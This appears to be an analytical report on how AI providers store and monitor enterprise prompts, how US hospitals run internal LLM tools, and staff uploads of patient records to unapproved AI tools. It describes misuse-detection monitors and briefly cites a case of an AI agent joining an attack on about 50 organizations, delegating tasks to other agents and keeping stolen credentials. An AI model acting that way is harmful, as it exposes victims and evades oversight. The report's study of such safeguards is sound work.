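Among customers, banks and other large companies objected most publicly. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports their concerns after talks with more than 100 organizations. They generally accepted the security reasons for keeping data, but were concerned that a provider storing text becomes one more company they have to vet, name to their own customers and write into contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, and they wanted their own trained staff to review anything the monitoring flagged.

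OpenAI wrote in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that retention requirements conflict with many organizations' security obligations or with their commitments to the people they serve.

Anthropic's access controls do a fair amount to keep reviewers from reading a hospital's stored notes. Encryption and a short retention period reduce what a thief could get. Neither helps much against a court, which can order a provider that holds readable text, or the keys to it, to keep the text or hand it over.

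### The 2025 preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for copyright infringement, and other news organizations brought similar claims. The publishers suspected that some users had used ChatGPT to obtain their articles, and that evidence of this was being lost as OpenAI deleted conversations. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

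OpenAI told customers that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and API customers without ZDR, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities) or API customers with ZDR. So a small clinic paying for ChatGPT Team would have had its conversations kept, even though it was a business customer and had been told they would be deleted.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but the company still held what it had saved by then. That November, Judge Wang ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. These came from consumer accounts, and there is no sign that they included hospital records held under a BAA.

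The case shows that a court can override a provider's promise to delete data. A BAA does not change this, because it lets the vendor make disclosures that the law requires. The order did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve. The order arose from a dispute about news articles and lasted a little over four months, and Anthropic's rule covers a rolling 30 days of text, so a similar order seems unlikely to catch one hospital's notes in any given month. However, the hospital could not prevent such an order and might have trouble explaining it to patients.

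### OpenAI's design: Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The company agreed with Anthropic that some misuse can be seen only by looking across conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that a user might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or detection tools in another. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they could suggest that the user is preparing a cyberattack.

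The two companies disagreed about who should hold the text. In OpenAI's design for ZDR customers, it works in roughly these steps:

1. The customer sets up storage on infrastructure it controls, and its prompts and answers stay there.
2. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives a signal that gives the category and severity of the activity without any of the text. It can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account.
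4. The customer gets the full alert and investigates it in its own records. It can share text with OpenAI to appeal or to help an investigation, but does not have to.

OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys.

In both versions software has to read the text, so the guarantee depends on people being unable to access what it reads. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on this problem, proposes technical guarantees such as confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software the machine is running. The talk also lists problems with such systems, including appeals, security incidents and software updates. An update could change what a system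 does with the text after a customer has checked it.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argued that OpenAI keeps only the alert and leaves the evidence with the customer, while Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate for itself. He thinks OpenAI's approach shifts the burden of investigation to the customer, and that verifying what the system finds will be harder than building it. A hospital would need someone who can tell whether an alert about "biological" content reflects a stolen password or a microbiologist's notes.

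### Anthropic's design: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It also keeps the text in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of the text for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that customers must still store their data for the system to monitor, though under their own retention policies.

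When the system finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", containing no prompts or responses, for the customer's security team. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), no staff at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations, and neither company trains models or classifiers on them. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the system and the data stays inside that provider's environment.

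Customers have to switch on customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separately. A hospital that turned on only the keys would still have its text in Anthropic's storage. Anthropic is also less explicit than OpenAI about what it learns itself. It describes the alerts that go to the customer, but not whether it also receives a category and severity signal. It presumably learns something, since its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic.

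EFS supports part of the privacy argument. If automated systems can find the patterns in a customer's own storage, Anthropic did not need to hold the text to find them. With EFS, it gave up its staff's ability to confirm an alert by reading the conversation. Anthropic accepts that human review still adds value, because a person can clear false alarms and recognize real misuse.

It is harder to judge how much safety either arrangement provides. Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent took part in an operation against roughly 50 organizations, handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case is good evidence that such attacks happen, but Anthropic's policy page and announcement give no count of attacks that checks on single requests missed and stored text revealed. A hospital's traffic may not need the same scrutiny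 as everyone else's, since a tool that drafts discharge summaries is an unlikely place to plan an attack. The better reason to monitor it is that a thief with the hospital's access key could use the model in the hospital's name.

### Where the two systems stand in December 2026

EFS became available in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on November 23, and Pogorelec described it two days later as a public beta for eligible organizations. EFS works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come, so a hospital that gets Claude through Microsoft cannot use it.

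In the meantime, Anthropic has offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on the Fable models for internal applications, and it can withdraw the offer. Customers can apply, but Anthropic decides who is eligible. Companies that build products on Claude may offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. A hospital that uses Claude through an AI scribe therefore depends on what the scribe's maker has negotiated.

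OpenAI's developer documentation now includes ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option, with its own setup guide. Customers need approval and must provide the storage. The documentation also lets OpenAI keep text despite ZDR in two cases, which narrows the difference between the companies. First, OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if it gives written notice, and may then keep the text in encrypted logs that are normally closed to its staff. Second, it may keep text that its classifiers flag, and have people read it, where it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

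A hospital with a BAA may keep sending PHI to the eligible endpoints under either arrangement. Under the second, an OpenAI reviewer could lawfully read a flagged clinical note. A hospital that chose OpenAI for its stance on ZDR should therefore ask which arrangement could apply to the model it wants.

It is also unclear how EFS fits with Anthropic's BAA. Anthropic's table of covered configurations does not list EFS, and the BAA excludes beta features, such as Anthropic's slide and document tools. Whether a monitoring system in public beta counts as an excluded feature depends on the contract.

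Storing the text would cost a hospital little. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills for storage and data transfer. If a chart-search tool ran 10,000 tasks a day at 0.39 million tokens each, which was typical for most users at Duke, a month of prompts would come to roughly half a terabyte, assuming about four characters per token. The security work would cost more, because the hospital would have a month of readable patient text in one place and would have to include it in its risk analysis, restrict access to it and answer any court order for it. Hospitals that log every exchange, as Duke and Stanford do, already hold a store like this.

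### No recorded reaction from hospitals

Anthropic lists healthcare among the industries it consulted on EFS, but the organizations it names are mostly banks, payment companies and technology firms, and none is identifiable as a hospital. The reports by Axios, Pogorelec and CBINEWS do not quote a hospital either. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that designs like OpenAI's might lower the barrier to AI in healthcare, depending on how companies implement them and what regulators say. This forecast does not show that any hospital had held back.

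Hospitals' silence is weak evidence that the rule caused them no trouble, since they rarely comment in public on a supplier's terms. But few were probably shut out for long. The rule did not apply to hospitals with HIPAA-ready accounts or those using older Claude models, and Anthropic announced its temporary exception for eligible ZDR customers twelve weeks after the rule began. The hospitals most likely to have been affected were those whose own policies required ZDR for every model, and there seems to be no public count of them.

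## US hospitals: approved internal tools and unapproved uploads

A hospital concerned about an AI provider storing its prompts can arrange to keep the only copy itself. Boston Children's Hospital did this in late 2023 when it launched InternalGPT, a chatbot for its staff, and other US teaching hospitals have built similar gateways. In 2026, several hospitals had to tell patients that an employee had put their records into an unapproved AI tool.

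### How the gateways work

*Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boston Children's Hospital handles a prompt. The employee signs in with hospital credentials from inside the hospital's private network. The hospital's servers on Amazon's cloud then send the prompt over an encrypted connection to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure, under a business associate agreement. Azure doesn't keep the prompt or the answer, and the hospital stores both in an encrypted database. Staff may enter protected health information unaltered, including names.

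Stanford Medicine opened a comparable chat tool, SecureGPT, on January 29, 2024. By early 2026 it offered 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek (Shah, Ambers et al., *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, 2026). SecureGPT had no access to the medical record, so clinicians had to copy text from the chart and paste it in. This is tolerable for a single letter but impractical for a patient with years of notes.

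Stanford built ChatEHR to solve this problem. Clinicians open a tab inside the record, choose the types of data and the time period to include, and ask a question. Duke's Scout works in much the same way and links each claim to its source note. It carries no information over from one task to the next. The Duke team estimated Scout's costs from Azure's prices for OpenAI models, so Scout presumably sends its prompts to Azure.

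Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) queried patient data with OpenAI and Anthropic models through Versa, a gateway that UCSF runs under a BAA with the model providers. In *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, they write that prompts do not leave the institutional network because they pass through an AWS endpoint on UCSF's premises. As with Groningen's statement about its "secure infrastructure", this probably means that the traffic stays off the public internet, not off the cloud company's computers.

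As a further safeguard, the UCSF researchers used a copy of the records from which the university had already removed a fixed list of identifiers, and they sent the models no free-text notes. A clinician using a chart tool cannot leave out the notes, because they are what the clinician wants to ask about.

### What staff may do with them

Boston Children's gave an account to any of its roughly 15,800 employees who filled in a form with a sentence or two on what they wanted it for. The main restriction was a monthly allowance of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, which the hospital raised case by case for people who kept reaching it. That is enough for letters and emails, but a typical chart-search task at Duke would have used four to eight months' allowance.

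Stanford and Duke restricted their chart tools to narrower groups. Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants), who first had to watch a training video. The video stresses that users must check the model's output before relying on it for a decision. From Stanford's own monitoring, Shah and colleagues estimate that an average ChatEHR summary contains 0.73 statements with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradict it.

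At Duke, 8,306 accounts became eligible for Scout in July 2026. Account holders had to complete a course of about 11 minutes and accept that Duke would log their use. Duke designed Scout not to diagnose or recommend treatment. It left registered nurses out of the July expansion, although 148 had used Scout during the earlier trial and limited launch and had run more tasks per person than attending physicians. HIPAA does not bar nurses from using such a tool, so this was Duke's own choice.

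Duke also has rules for prompts that staff save and share, which it calls SmartTasks. Yeh and colleagues set out four levels:

| Who uses the saved prompt | What Duke requires |
|---|---|
| One person | The user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 people | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patient cases |
| About 6 to 20 people | At least 30 evaluated runs, teaching material and a central review |
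| Everyone eligible | Governance approval, continuing automated checks and reports of major problems |

By August 2026 staff had saved 752 of these prompts, and two had reached the top level. The requirements all concern whether the answers are correct, because the security review had already settled the privacy questions for Scout as a whole.

Between May and July 2026, Duke stopped letting users search a patient's entire history and set a two-year limit instead. This reduced the amount of patient data sent, though Yeh and colleagues discuss it as a matter of cost. The median full-history task cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a search of the last 30 days. HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard also favors sending less data, and a hospital that found the standard too vague to apply might get a similar result by limiting costs.

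### How long approval took

Stanford's team began with an experimental version in April 2023 and settled on the idea of ChatEHR that November. It built prototypes through mid-2024, gave the tool to 15 users in January 2025 and had about 150 by June. In August, the team presented the pilot's results to Stanford's executives, who approved a general launch. The launch began on September 9, which was 22 months after the team settled on the idea.

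Privacy approval probably accounts for little of this. SecureGPT had been handling patient records since January 2024, more than 19 months before ChatEHR's launch, so Stanford had already accepted in principle that PHI could go to these models. Executive approval took about a month at most. Much of the remaining work was engineering. According to Stanford HAI, the team first used a reporting database that updated only once a night, then tried to combine it with live messages from hospital systems, and finally rebuilt the data supply around a standard format for exchanging health records. But Stanford has not published a breakdown of the time by cause, and some of the engineering went into making the connection secure.

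Duke's timetable is easier to break down by stage. The first users in the study's logs ran tasks on September 10, 2025, and system-wide access began 302 days later. The randomized trial ended in December, and the approval reviews followed, ending on April 27. The reviews delayed the general launch by about four of those ten months if no other work could overlap with them, and probably by less. In the ten weeks between the last approval and the launch, Duke released the training course, corrected the model's habit of adding up medication doses, and fixed a rare fault that could have let Scout answer without supporting evidence.

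In the meantime, people could still join through the research protocol, as 40 in psychiatry and behavioral health and 16 at the transplant center did. But they had to give written consent as research participants, which takes more effort than opening a menu.

The restricted access seems to have held use down. An average of 2.9 people a day tried Scout for the first time before July 9, and 61 a day did so in the following 29 days, which Yeh and colleagues report as a 21-fold increase. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the launch, because the earlier average includes months when few people had heard of the tool. The number of first-time users rose eightfold, from 62 in the last full week before launch week to 495 in launch week. Scout also became available inside the record system to thousands more people at the same time. The jump therefore reflects the effect of opening up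 the tool in general, and the privacy review was only one of the things that had kept it closed.

### How many people use them

| Tool | Who could use it | Early use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke's Scout | 8,306 eligible accounts | 1,768 new users in 29 days | 21% |
| Stanford's ChatEHR | About 7,000 clinicians | 1,075 trained users in about three months | 15% |
| Boston Children's InternalGPT | About 15,800 employees | 1,134 users in 14 months | 7% |

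These shares are only roughly comparable because Boston's figure counts every employee, while the others count mostly doctors. Boston's tool also dates from when models were weaker. Still, the tools built into the medical record spread faster than the plain chat window, which fits Stanford's experience with SecureGPT.

Use of the chart tools has continued to grow. Stanford's ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026, according to the *ChatEHR* page of the Shah Lab, the group behind the tool. At Duke, 2,635 people had used Scout to run 80,465 tasks on the records of about 37,000 patients by August 6. Retention at Duke was moderate, with 46% of the people who could be followed for six months still using Scout in the sixth.

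Boston is the most useful case for judging whether privacy rules hold back use, because the hospital had already dealt with them. It had the BAA, let staff enter PHI, and offered the tool free to everyone. Only 2,149 people asked for access, of whom 721 never logged in and another 294 logged in but never sent a prompt. About 460 people, or 3% of the workforce, became regular users.

The hospital asked people who had never started using the tool, or had soon stopped, why. Of the 142 who answered, 51.4% said they had not had time to explore it and 21.8% could not work out how to use it. Only five people (3.5%) cited concerns about compliance or regulation. The response rate was about 10%, and people worried about compliance may never have asked for an account. Still, once a hospital has an approved tool, lack of time and inconvenience seem to be the main things holding staff back.

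Surveys of intentions had suggested much greater demand. In *ChatGPT Use Among Pediatric Health Care Providers*, published in 2024, 272 of 367 respondents (74%) said they would use a HIPAA-compliant version of ChatGPT. That survey covered only clinicians, so the comparison with Boston's 7% is inexact, but the gap is large enough that hospitals should not treat keen interest in a survey as a forecast of use. Even with a compliant tool, only 37% of those who answered said they would be comfortable entering whole notes from a chart, which suggests that some clinicians are more cautious than the rules require.

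### The upload at Loma Linda

Loma Linda University Health, an academic health system in southern California, reported that someone uploaded a file of patient information to an external AI platform on May 25, during a research study that its ethics board had approved. In a notice posted on July 27, it described the upload as inadvertent (Loma Linda University Health, 2026).

The file may have included medical record numbers, dates of birth and limited clinical information about orthopedic care. It did not include Social Security numbers, financial or insurance details, or complete treatment records. The list of exposed items does not include names. Only someone with access to the hospital's systems can identify a patient from a record number, but an acquaintance could recognize a patient from a date of birth and details of an operation.

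Loma Linda investigated, asked the platform to delete the file, and began reviewing its policies and training on outside technology. It did not say whether the platform complied. It also did not name the platform or say whether the account was personal, which makes the risk harder to judge. Alder noted in *Data Breaches Announced by Loma Linda University Health & UCLA Health* that the hospital had not disclosed how many patients were affected.

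The notice also omits the date the hospital discovered the upload. Its reference number begins with 260528, which may be a date. If Loma Linda opened the case on May 28, it posted the notice 60 days later, on the last day HIPAA allows for telling patients.

Ethics approval did not prevent the upload. An ethics board reviews a study's plan for patients' data, and a researcher who then uses a website to clean up a file has departed from that plan, possibly without noticing.

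### The upload at Johns Hopkins

In the larger case, an employee at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore exposed data by uploading it to an unauthorized AI tool (Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*, October 25). Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, October 26).

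The fullest account of an unapproved upload is *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), a local news report that relays the hospital's statement. During an internal review, the hospital found that an employee had uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool it had not approved. The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026 and may have contained patients' names, medical record and account numbers, dates of admission and treatment, departments, medications and doctors' names. It did not contain Social Security or financial account numbers.

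This is more revealing than the Loma Linda file, because a name next to a department and a drug is often enough to infer a diagnosis.

The hospital told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the file from the tool's history, and asked the company that runs the tool to delete the data as well. On October 22, the hospital started mailing letters to patients, offering 12 months of free credit monitoring. Credit monitoring, a standard response to a breach, does little here because the file contained none of the information a thief would normally need to open an account. The harm to a patient would come from someone learning about the treatment.

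The hospital reacted fairly quickly, sending the letters within about seven weeks of the upload, which cannot have happened before September because the spreadsheet's data ran into that month. The published accounts do not report which tool the employee used, what the employee was trying to do, or whether the tool's provider deleted its copy, kept it for monitoring or used it for training. Clearing a conversation from a user's history does not show that the provider deleted its copy. Hopkins already had approved AI tools and responded in part by teaching staff more about them.

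### Smaller cases from the same year

The Taiwanese news article *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026) summarizes two further cases from The HIPAA Journal, an American trade publication. Staff at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered patient information into AI and machine learning tools between June 10 and June 20, against the institution's policy. The data included medical record numbers, radiology examination numbers and clinical details such as diagnoses and past operations, but no names. Stempniak (2026) reported in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that the institution learned of this only on September 6. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and said it had seen no sign of misuse.

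The other case involved two mental health facilities run by Washington State. An employee at one of them, the Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility, had repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries, with patients' names, diagnoses and medications. The state wrote to the families of 12 patients. Similar uploads affected four patients at Western State Hospital.

Only the Washington cases involved drafting text about one patient, which hospital chatbots do well. The Loma Linda and Weill Cornell uploads came from research, and the Hopkins file was a table of more than 3,000 people. Scout handles one patient at a time, so a tool like it would not have helped with any of those three. InternalGPT might not have either. At a guess of 40 tokens per row, the Hopkins spreadsheet would come to about 127,000 tokens, more than a month's allowance in Boston. Hospitals that design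 their gateways for bedside clinicians may be leaving out the staff who handle the largest files.

All four cases are good evidence that staff send identifiable records to tools their hospital has no contract for, and they justify some caution. They do not show whether a cloud model under contract with the hospital is safe, and none of the accounts describes a leak from a gateway. They are therefore not a reason to refuse cloud services altogether.

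### Surveys of unapproved use

Public notices can't show how common unapproved AI use is, because a hospital has to discover an upload before it can report it. The available figures come from surveys by companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

Wolters Kluwer Health's *Shadow AI* surveyed 518 full-time staff of hospitals and health systems online in December 2025, including 256 providers and 262 administrators. Wolters Kluwer publishes the clinical reference service UpToDate, and the report ends with an invitation to try UpToDate's AI version. About 17% of respondents said they had used an AI tool that their organization had not authorized, and another 40% had come across one without using it. Fierce Healthcare's headline, *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, combines the two groups, which makes the problem sound more than three times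 as large as the admitted use. One in ten respondents had used an unapproved tool for direct patient care.

The company did not report how many people had entered patient data. A doctor who asks a public chatbot a general question about drug interactions may have broken a hospital rule but has not disclosed PHI.

Some of the report's more detailed claims rest on very few people. It describes clinicians as more likely to experiment, because 26% of the providers who had used unapproved tools did so out of curiosity, compared with 10% of the administrators. But only 15% of providers, about 38 people, had used such tools, so the 26% is about ten people. Administrators were slightly more likely to have used one, at 19%.

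Black Book Market Research asked more directly about patient data. *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*, from Becker's Hospital Review, summarizes its survey of 92 leaders and 136 front-line staff, published in December 2025. Black Book sells research to the health technology industry, so it too benefits from striking results. Among the front-line staff, 58% had used a generic AI tool such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini for work in the past month, and 39% did so at least weekly. Of those who used unapproved tools, 17% said they sometimes or often included identifiable patient data, and another 27% said they rarely did but that it might slip in.

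The 58% probably overstates unapproved use. Some hospitals have contracts for Copilot or a business version of ChatGPT, and it is unclear from the summary whether Black Book excluded their staff.

If the question about patient data went to the 58%, about 10% of the front-line staff surveyed (about 13 people) sometimes or often put identifiable records into these tools. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 16% even if the respondents were representative, and nothing indicates that they were. Even 6% would mean hundreds of employees at a large hospital group, far more than the published notices suggest. Either the survey is badly off or hospitals never find out about most uploads. The second seems likelier, given that Weill Cornell took eleven weeks to learn of uploads that broke its own policy.

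Many clinicians also don't know their hospital's rules. Wolters Kluwer commissioned another survey in March 2026, for which the polling company Ipsos questioned 203 physicians and 152 nurses. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 48% used generative AI at work every day, but only 27% said their organization had a published policy on it. About half of those who knew of a policy, or about one in seven of all respondents, said it listed which tools were approved and which were not. Some of the others may work at hospitals that have such a list but haven't made it known.

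### Do bans push staff to riskier tools?

Critics of strict hospital policies often argue that a ban makes privacy worse because staff who want to save time will use AI anyway, and if the hospital offers no safe tool, they will use a public one on their own phones. Wolters Kluwer similarly writes that staff without guidance or approved tools will experiment with generic ones.

The reasons people give for using unapproved tools offer some support for the argument. About a third of such users in the Wolters Kluwer survey, or roughly 30 people, said they had no approved tool or that the approved one lacked a function they needed. About half said they wanted to work faster, which fits the argument but would also be true of someone who simply preferred ChatGPT to the hospital's chatbot. The survey did not separate hospitals that ban AI from those that have no policy, so it can't isolate the effect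 of a ban.

Black Book found that front-line staff were 30% less likely to use unapproved AI weekly at organizations with mature AI governance. This is the closest thing to a comparison, but it is a correlation. Organizations with mature governance are probably richer and train their staff more, and their employees may be less willing to admit to breaking a rule. Even if governance did cause a 30% reduction, most unapproved use would remain.

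The Hopkins case is evidence against the stronger claim that an approved tool is enough to prevent unapproved uploads. The hospital had approved tools, but the employee still uploaded the spreadsheet to a public one. This is a single case, and without knowing the employee's reasons it is hard to say whether the approved tools were unsuitable, unfamiliar or just slower to open.

There seem to be no published data comparing the use of public chatbots at one hospital before and after it opened a gateway, which would be the obvious test. The figures from Boston, Stanford and Duke come from the logs of the approved tools, which record how many people used them but not whether those people stopped using other tools. Some of the people in Boston who stopped using InternalGPT said they had access to another AI platform or did not need one that complied with HIPAA, so at least a few staff were using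 both approved and outside tools, or only outside ones.

Many hospitals probably already have information that would better show how launching an approved internal tool affects staff use of public chatbots. A hospital that filters its staff's web traffic could count visits to public chatbots in the months before and after a launch, and compare them with visits at a hospital that had not yet launched a tool. It would need the comparison because chatbot use has been rising everywhere. The counts would miss personal phones, which are where a ban would be most likely to push people, so the hospital would also need an anonymous survey before and after the launch. Even good data from Stanford would mix the effect of its SecureGPT tool with that of a prohibition, because Stanford told staff at the time of the launch that public chatbots were not approved.

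## Notes with the names removed: the MIMIC research records

The patient data uploaded at Loma Linda and Weill Cornell apparently included no names, but both institutions still reported the uploads. Removing more identifying details could in principle solve this problem, because a note that meets HIPAA's de-identification standard is no longer PHI, and a hospital can send it to any model company without a BAA.

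*Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (2026) reports that an ethics committee in Sichuan, China, allowed researchers to send psychiatric notes to an outside model without a data processing agreement because they had first removed the identifiers on HIPAA's list. The researchers checked 500 notes by hand, about 5% of the total, and found and corrected seven details that might have identified someone indirectly. If the other notes contained such details at the same rate and nobody checked them, roughly 130 more went to the model company.

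### HIPAA's two standards

HIPAA allows two methods for de-identifying records. The first, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. These are names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than the year; telephone, fax, Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and license numbers; email, web and IP addresses; vehicle and device identifiers; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints; full-face photographs; and any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

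Some details may stay in a coarser form. The hospital can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and it can keep ages up to 89 but must group older patients as "90 or older". It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. This condition is easy to overlook because software can search for the 18 types of identifier but cannot check what the hospital knows.

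The second method is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical training must conclude that the expected recipient is very unlikely to be able to identify a patient, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. This method is more flexible because an expert might let exact dates stay if the recipient is trustworthy, but it suits a fixed dataset going to a known recipient. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, report that no published method applies expert determination to individual prompts.

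HIPAA also recognizes the limited data set, which can keep towns, ZIP codes and dates of service but is still PHI and requires a data use agreement. Since May 2025 the University of Cincinnati has normally given researchers who lack patients' consent either a limited data set or fully de-identified data. UC Center for Health Informatics' *UC Health Epic Data for Research Policy Update* tells them that removing the 18 identifiers makes it "impossible" to trace data back to a person, which is too strong a claim for free text.

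### Pseudonymized and anonymous data in Europe

The GDPR distinguishes pseudonymized data from anonymous data and does not list identifiers to remove. Data are pseudonymized if someone can link them to a person by using additional information kept separately, and they are still personal data for whoever holds that information. Data are anonymous, and fall outside the GDPR, if nobody can link them to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Which means are reasonably likely depends on cost, time and available technology, so better software can turn anonymous data into personal data.

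For years it was unclear whether pseudonymized data counted as personal data when the recipient didn't have the key. The EU Court of Justice addressed this on September 4, 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the database linking codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte. A lower court annulled that finding, but the Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment.

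The Court held that pseudonymized data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. However, the duty to inform people arises when the data are collected and depends on whether the collecting body can identify them. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it should have named Deloitte as a possible recipient. The case was about the privacy rules for EU institutions, which use the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

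The ruling helps hospitals a little. A hospital keeps the original record, so a pseudonymized note is still personal data for the hospital, which needs a legal basis for sending it and must tell patients who may receive it. The model company might be in Deloitte's position, but only if the text doesn't reveal who the patient is, which is much easier to ensure with a table of coded lab values than with a discharge summary. A hospital that relied on the ruling to skip the processor contract would be taking a real legal risk.

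### One note, cleaned by the list

Here is an invented emergency department note:

> Harold Pike, 91, MRN 4471902, of Rockport, Massachusetts, came in on March 4, 2026, after a fall at the reopening of the town lighthouse, where he was the last keeper. History of acromegaly, on pegvisomant. Last seen in the Hale Tower clinic in January. Daughter Joan (978-555-0142) will collect him.

Software that removes only the obvious items on the Safe Harbor list might produce this:

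> [Name], 90 or older, MRN [number], of [place], Massachusetts, came in on [date], 2026, after a fall at the reopening of the town lighthouse, where he was the last keeper. History of acromegaly, on pegvisomant. Last seen in the Hale Tower clinic in [date]. Daughter [name] ([number]) will collect him.

The software removed the name, record number, town, phone number and exact dates. But a web search for lighthouses that reopened in Massachusetts in 2026 would probably find the town, and a local newspaper may well have printed the keeper's name. The software also left in the name "Hale Tower", which identifies the hospital to anyone who knows its buildings.

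This version arguably does not meet Safe Harbor. Being the last keeper of a particular lighthouse is a unique identifying characteristic, and HHS's 2012 guidance gives a similar example, a patient whose record lists the occupation "current President of State University". Anyone at the hospital who read the sentence would also see that it could identify him, so a careful reviewer would delete the lighthouse and the tower.

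The remaining details then describe a man of 90 or older in Massachusetts with acromegaly, a rare hormonal disorder, who takes a rarely used drug for it. Very few people fit that description, and his pharmacy or insurer could identify him. Deleting the diagnosis as well would protect him better, but a model can't help with a note that has no medical content.

De-identified notes are also less suited to everyday care than to research. A discharge summary needs the admission date, the follow-up appointment and a relative's phone number, so the hospital would have to put these back after the model had finished. The review *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that faulty de-identification can also change clinically relevant facts.

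### What the software misses

Researchers measure these tools by recall, the share of identifiers a tool finds, and precision, the share of removed items that were identifiers. A tool with low recall exposes patients by leaving their identifiers in the notes, and one with low precision deletes useful text.

Three recent studies tested tools for finding identifiers in hospital text. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pediatric cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) used 3,650 radiology and pathology records from a group of hospitals in England, which clinicians had marked up. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin,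 2026) used Boston discharge summaries that were already de-identified and filled the gaps with invented names, dates and numbers, so the correct answers were known.

| Text | Tool | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Texas notes (Palacios and colleagues) | Stanford's TiDE, without its usual list of patient names | 75.9% |
| Texas notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% |
| English reports (Kuo and colleagues) | Microsoft's de-identification service | 95.0% |
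| English reports | GPT-4, with ten examples | 92.4% |
| Refilled Boston summaries (Burkin) | Stanford/Penn de-identifier | About 74% |
| Refilled Boston summaries | A 26-billion-parameter local model combined with older methods | 95.3% |

The refilled summaries had about 59 identifiers each, so a tool that missed 4.7% of them (a recall of 95%) still left nearly three in the average summary. Nearly all of the misses were names. Burkin had filled every gap of unclear type with a first name or surname, which may have produced some odd sentences and made these names harder to spot than real ones. Recall was above 99% for identifiers whose type was clear from the context.

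Average detection rates also mix harmless identifiers with dangerous ones. Of the 6,901 names in the English reports, only 31 belonged to patients, and nearly all the others belonged to doctors and other staff. Microsoft's service found 97.6% of names, but that rate is almost no help in estimating how often it would miss a patient's name. It found only 91.3% of medical record numbers, which anyone with access to the hospital's system can use to identify the patient.

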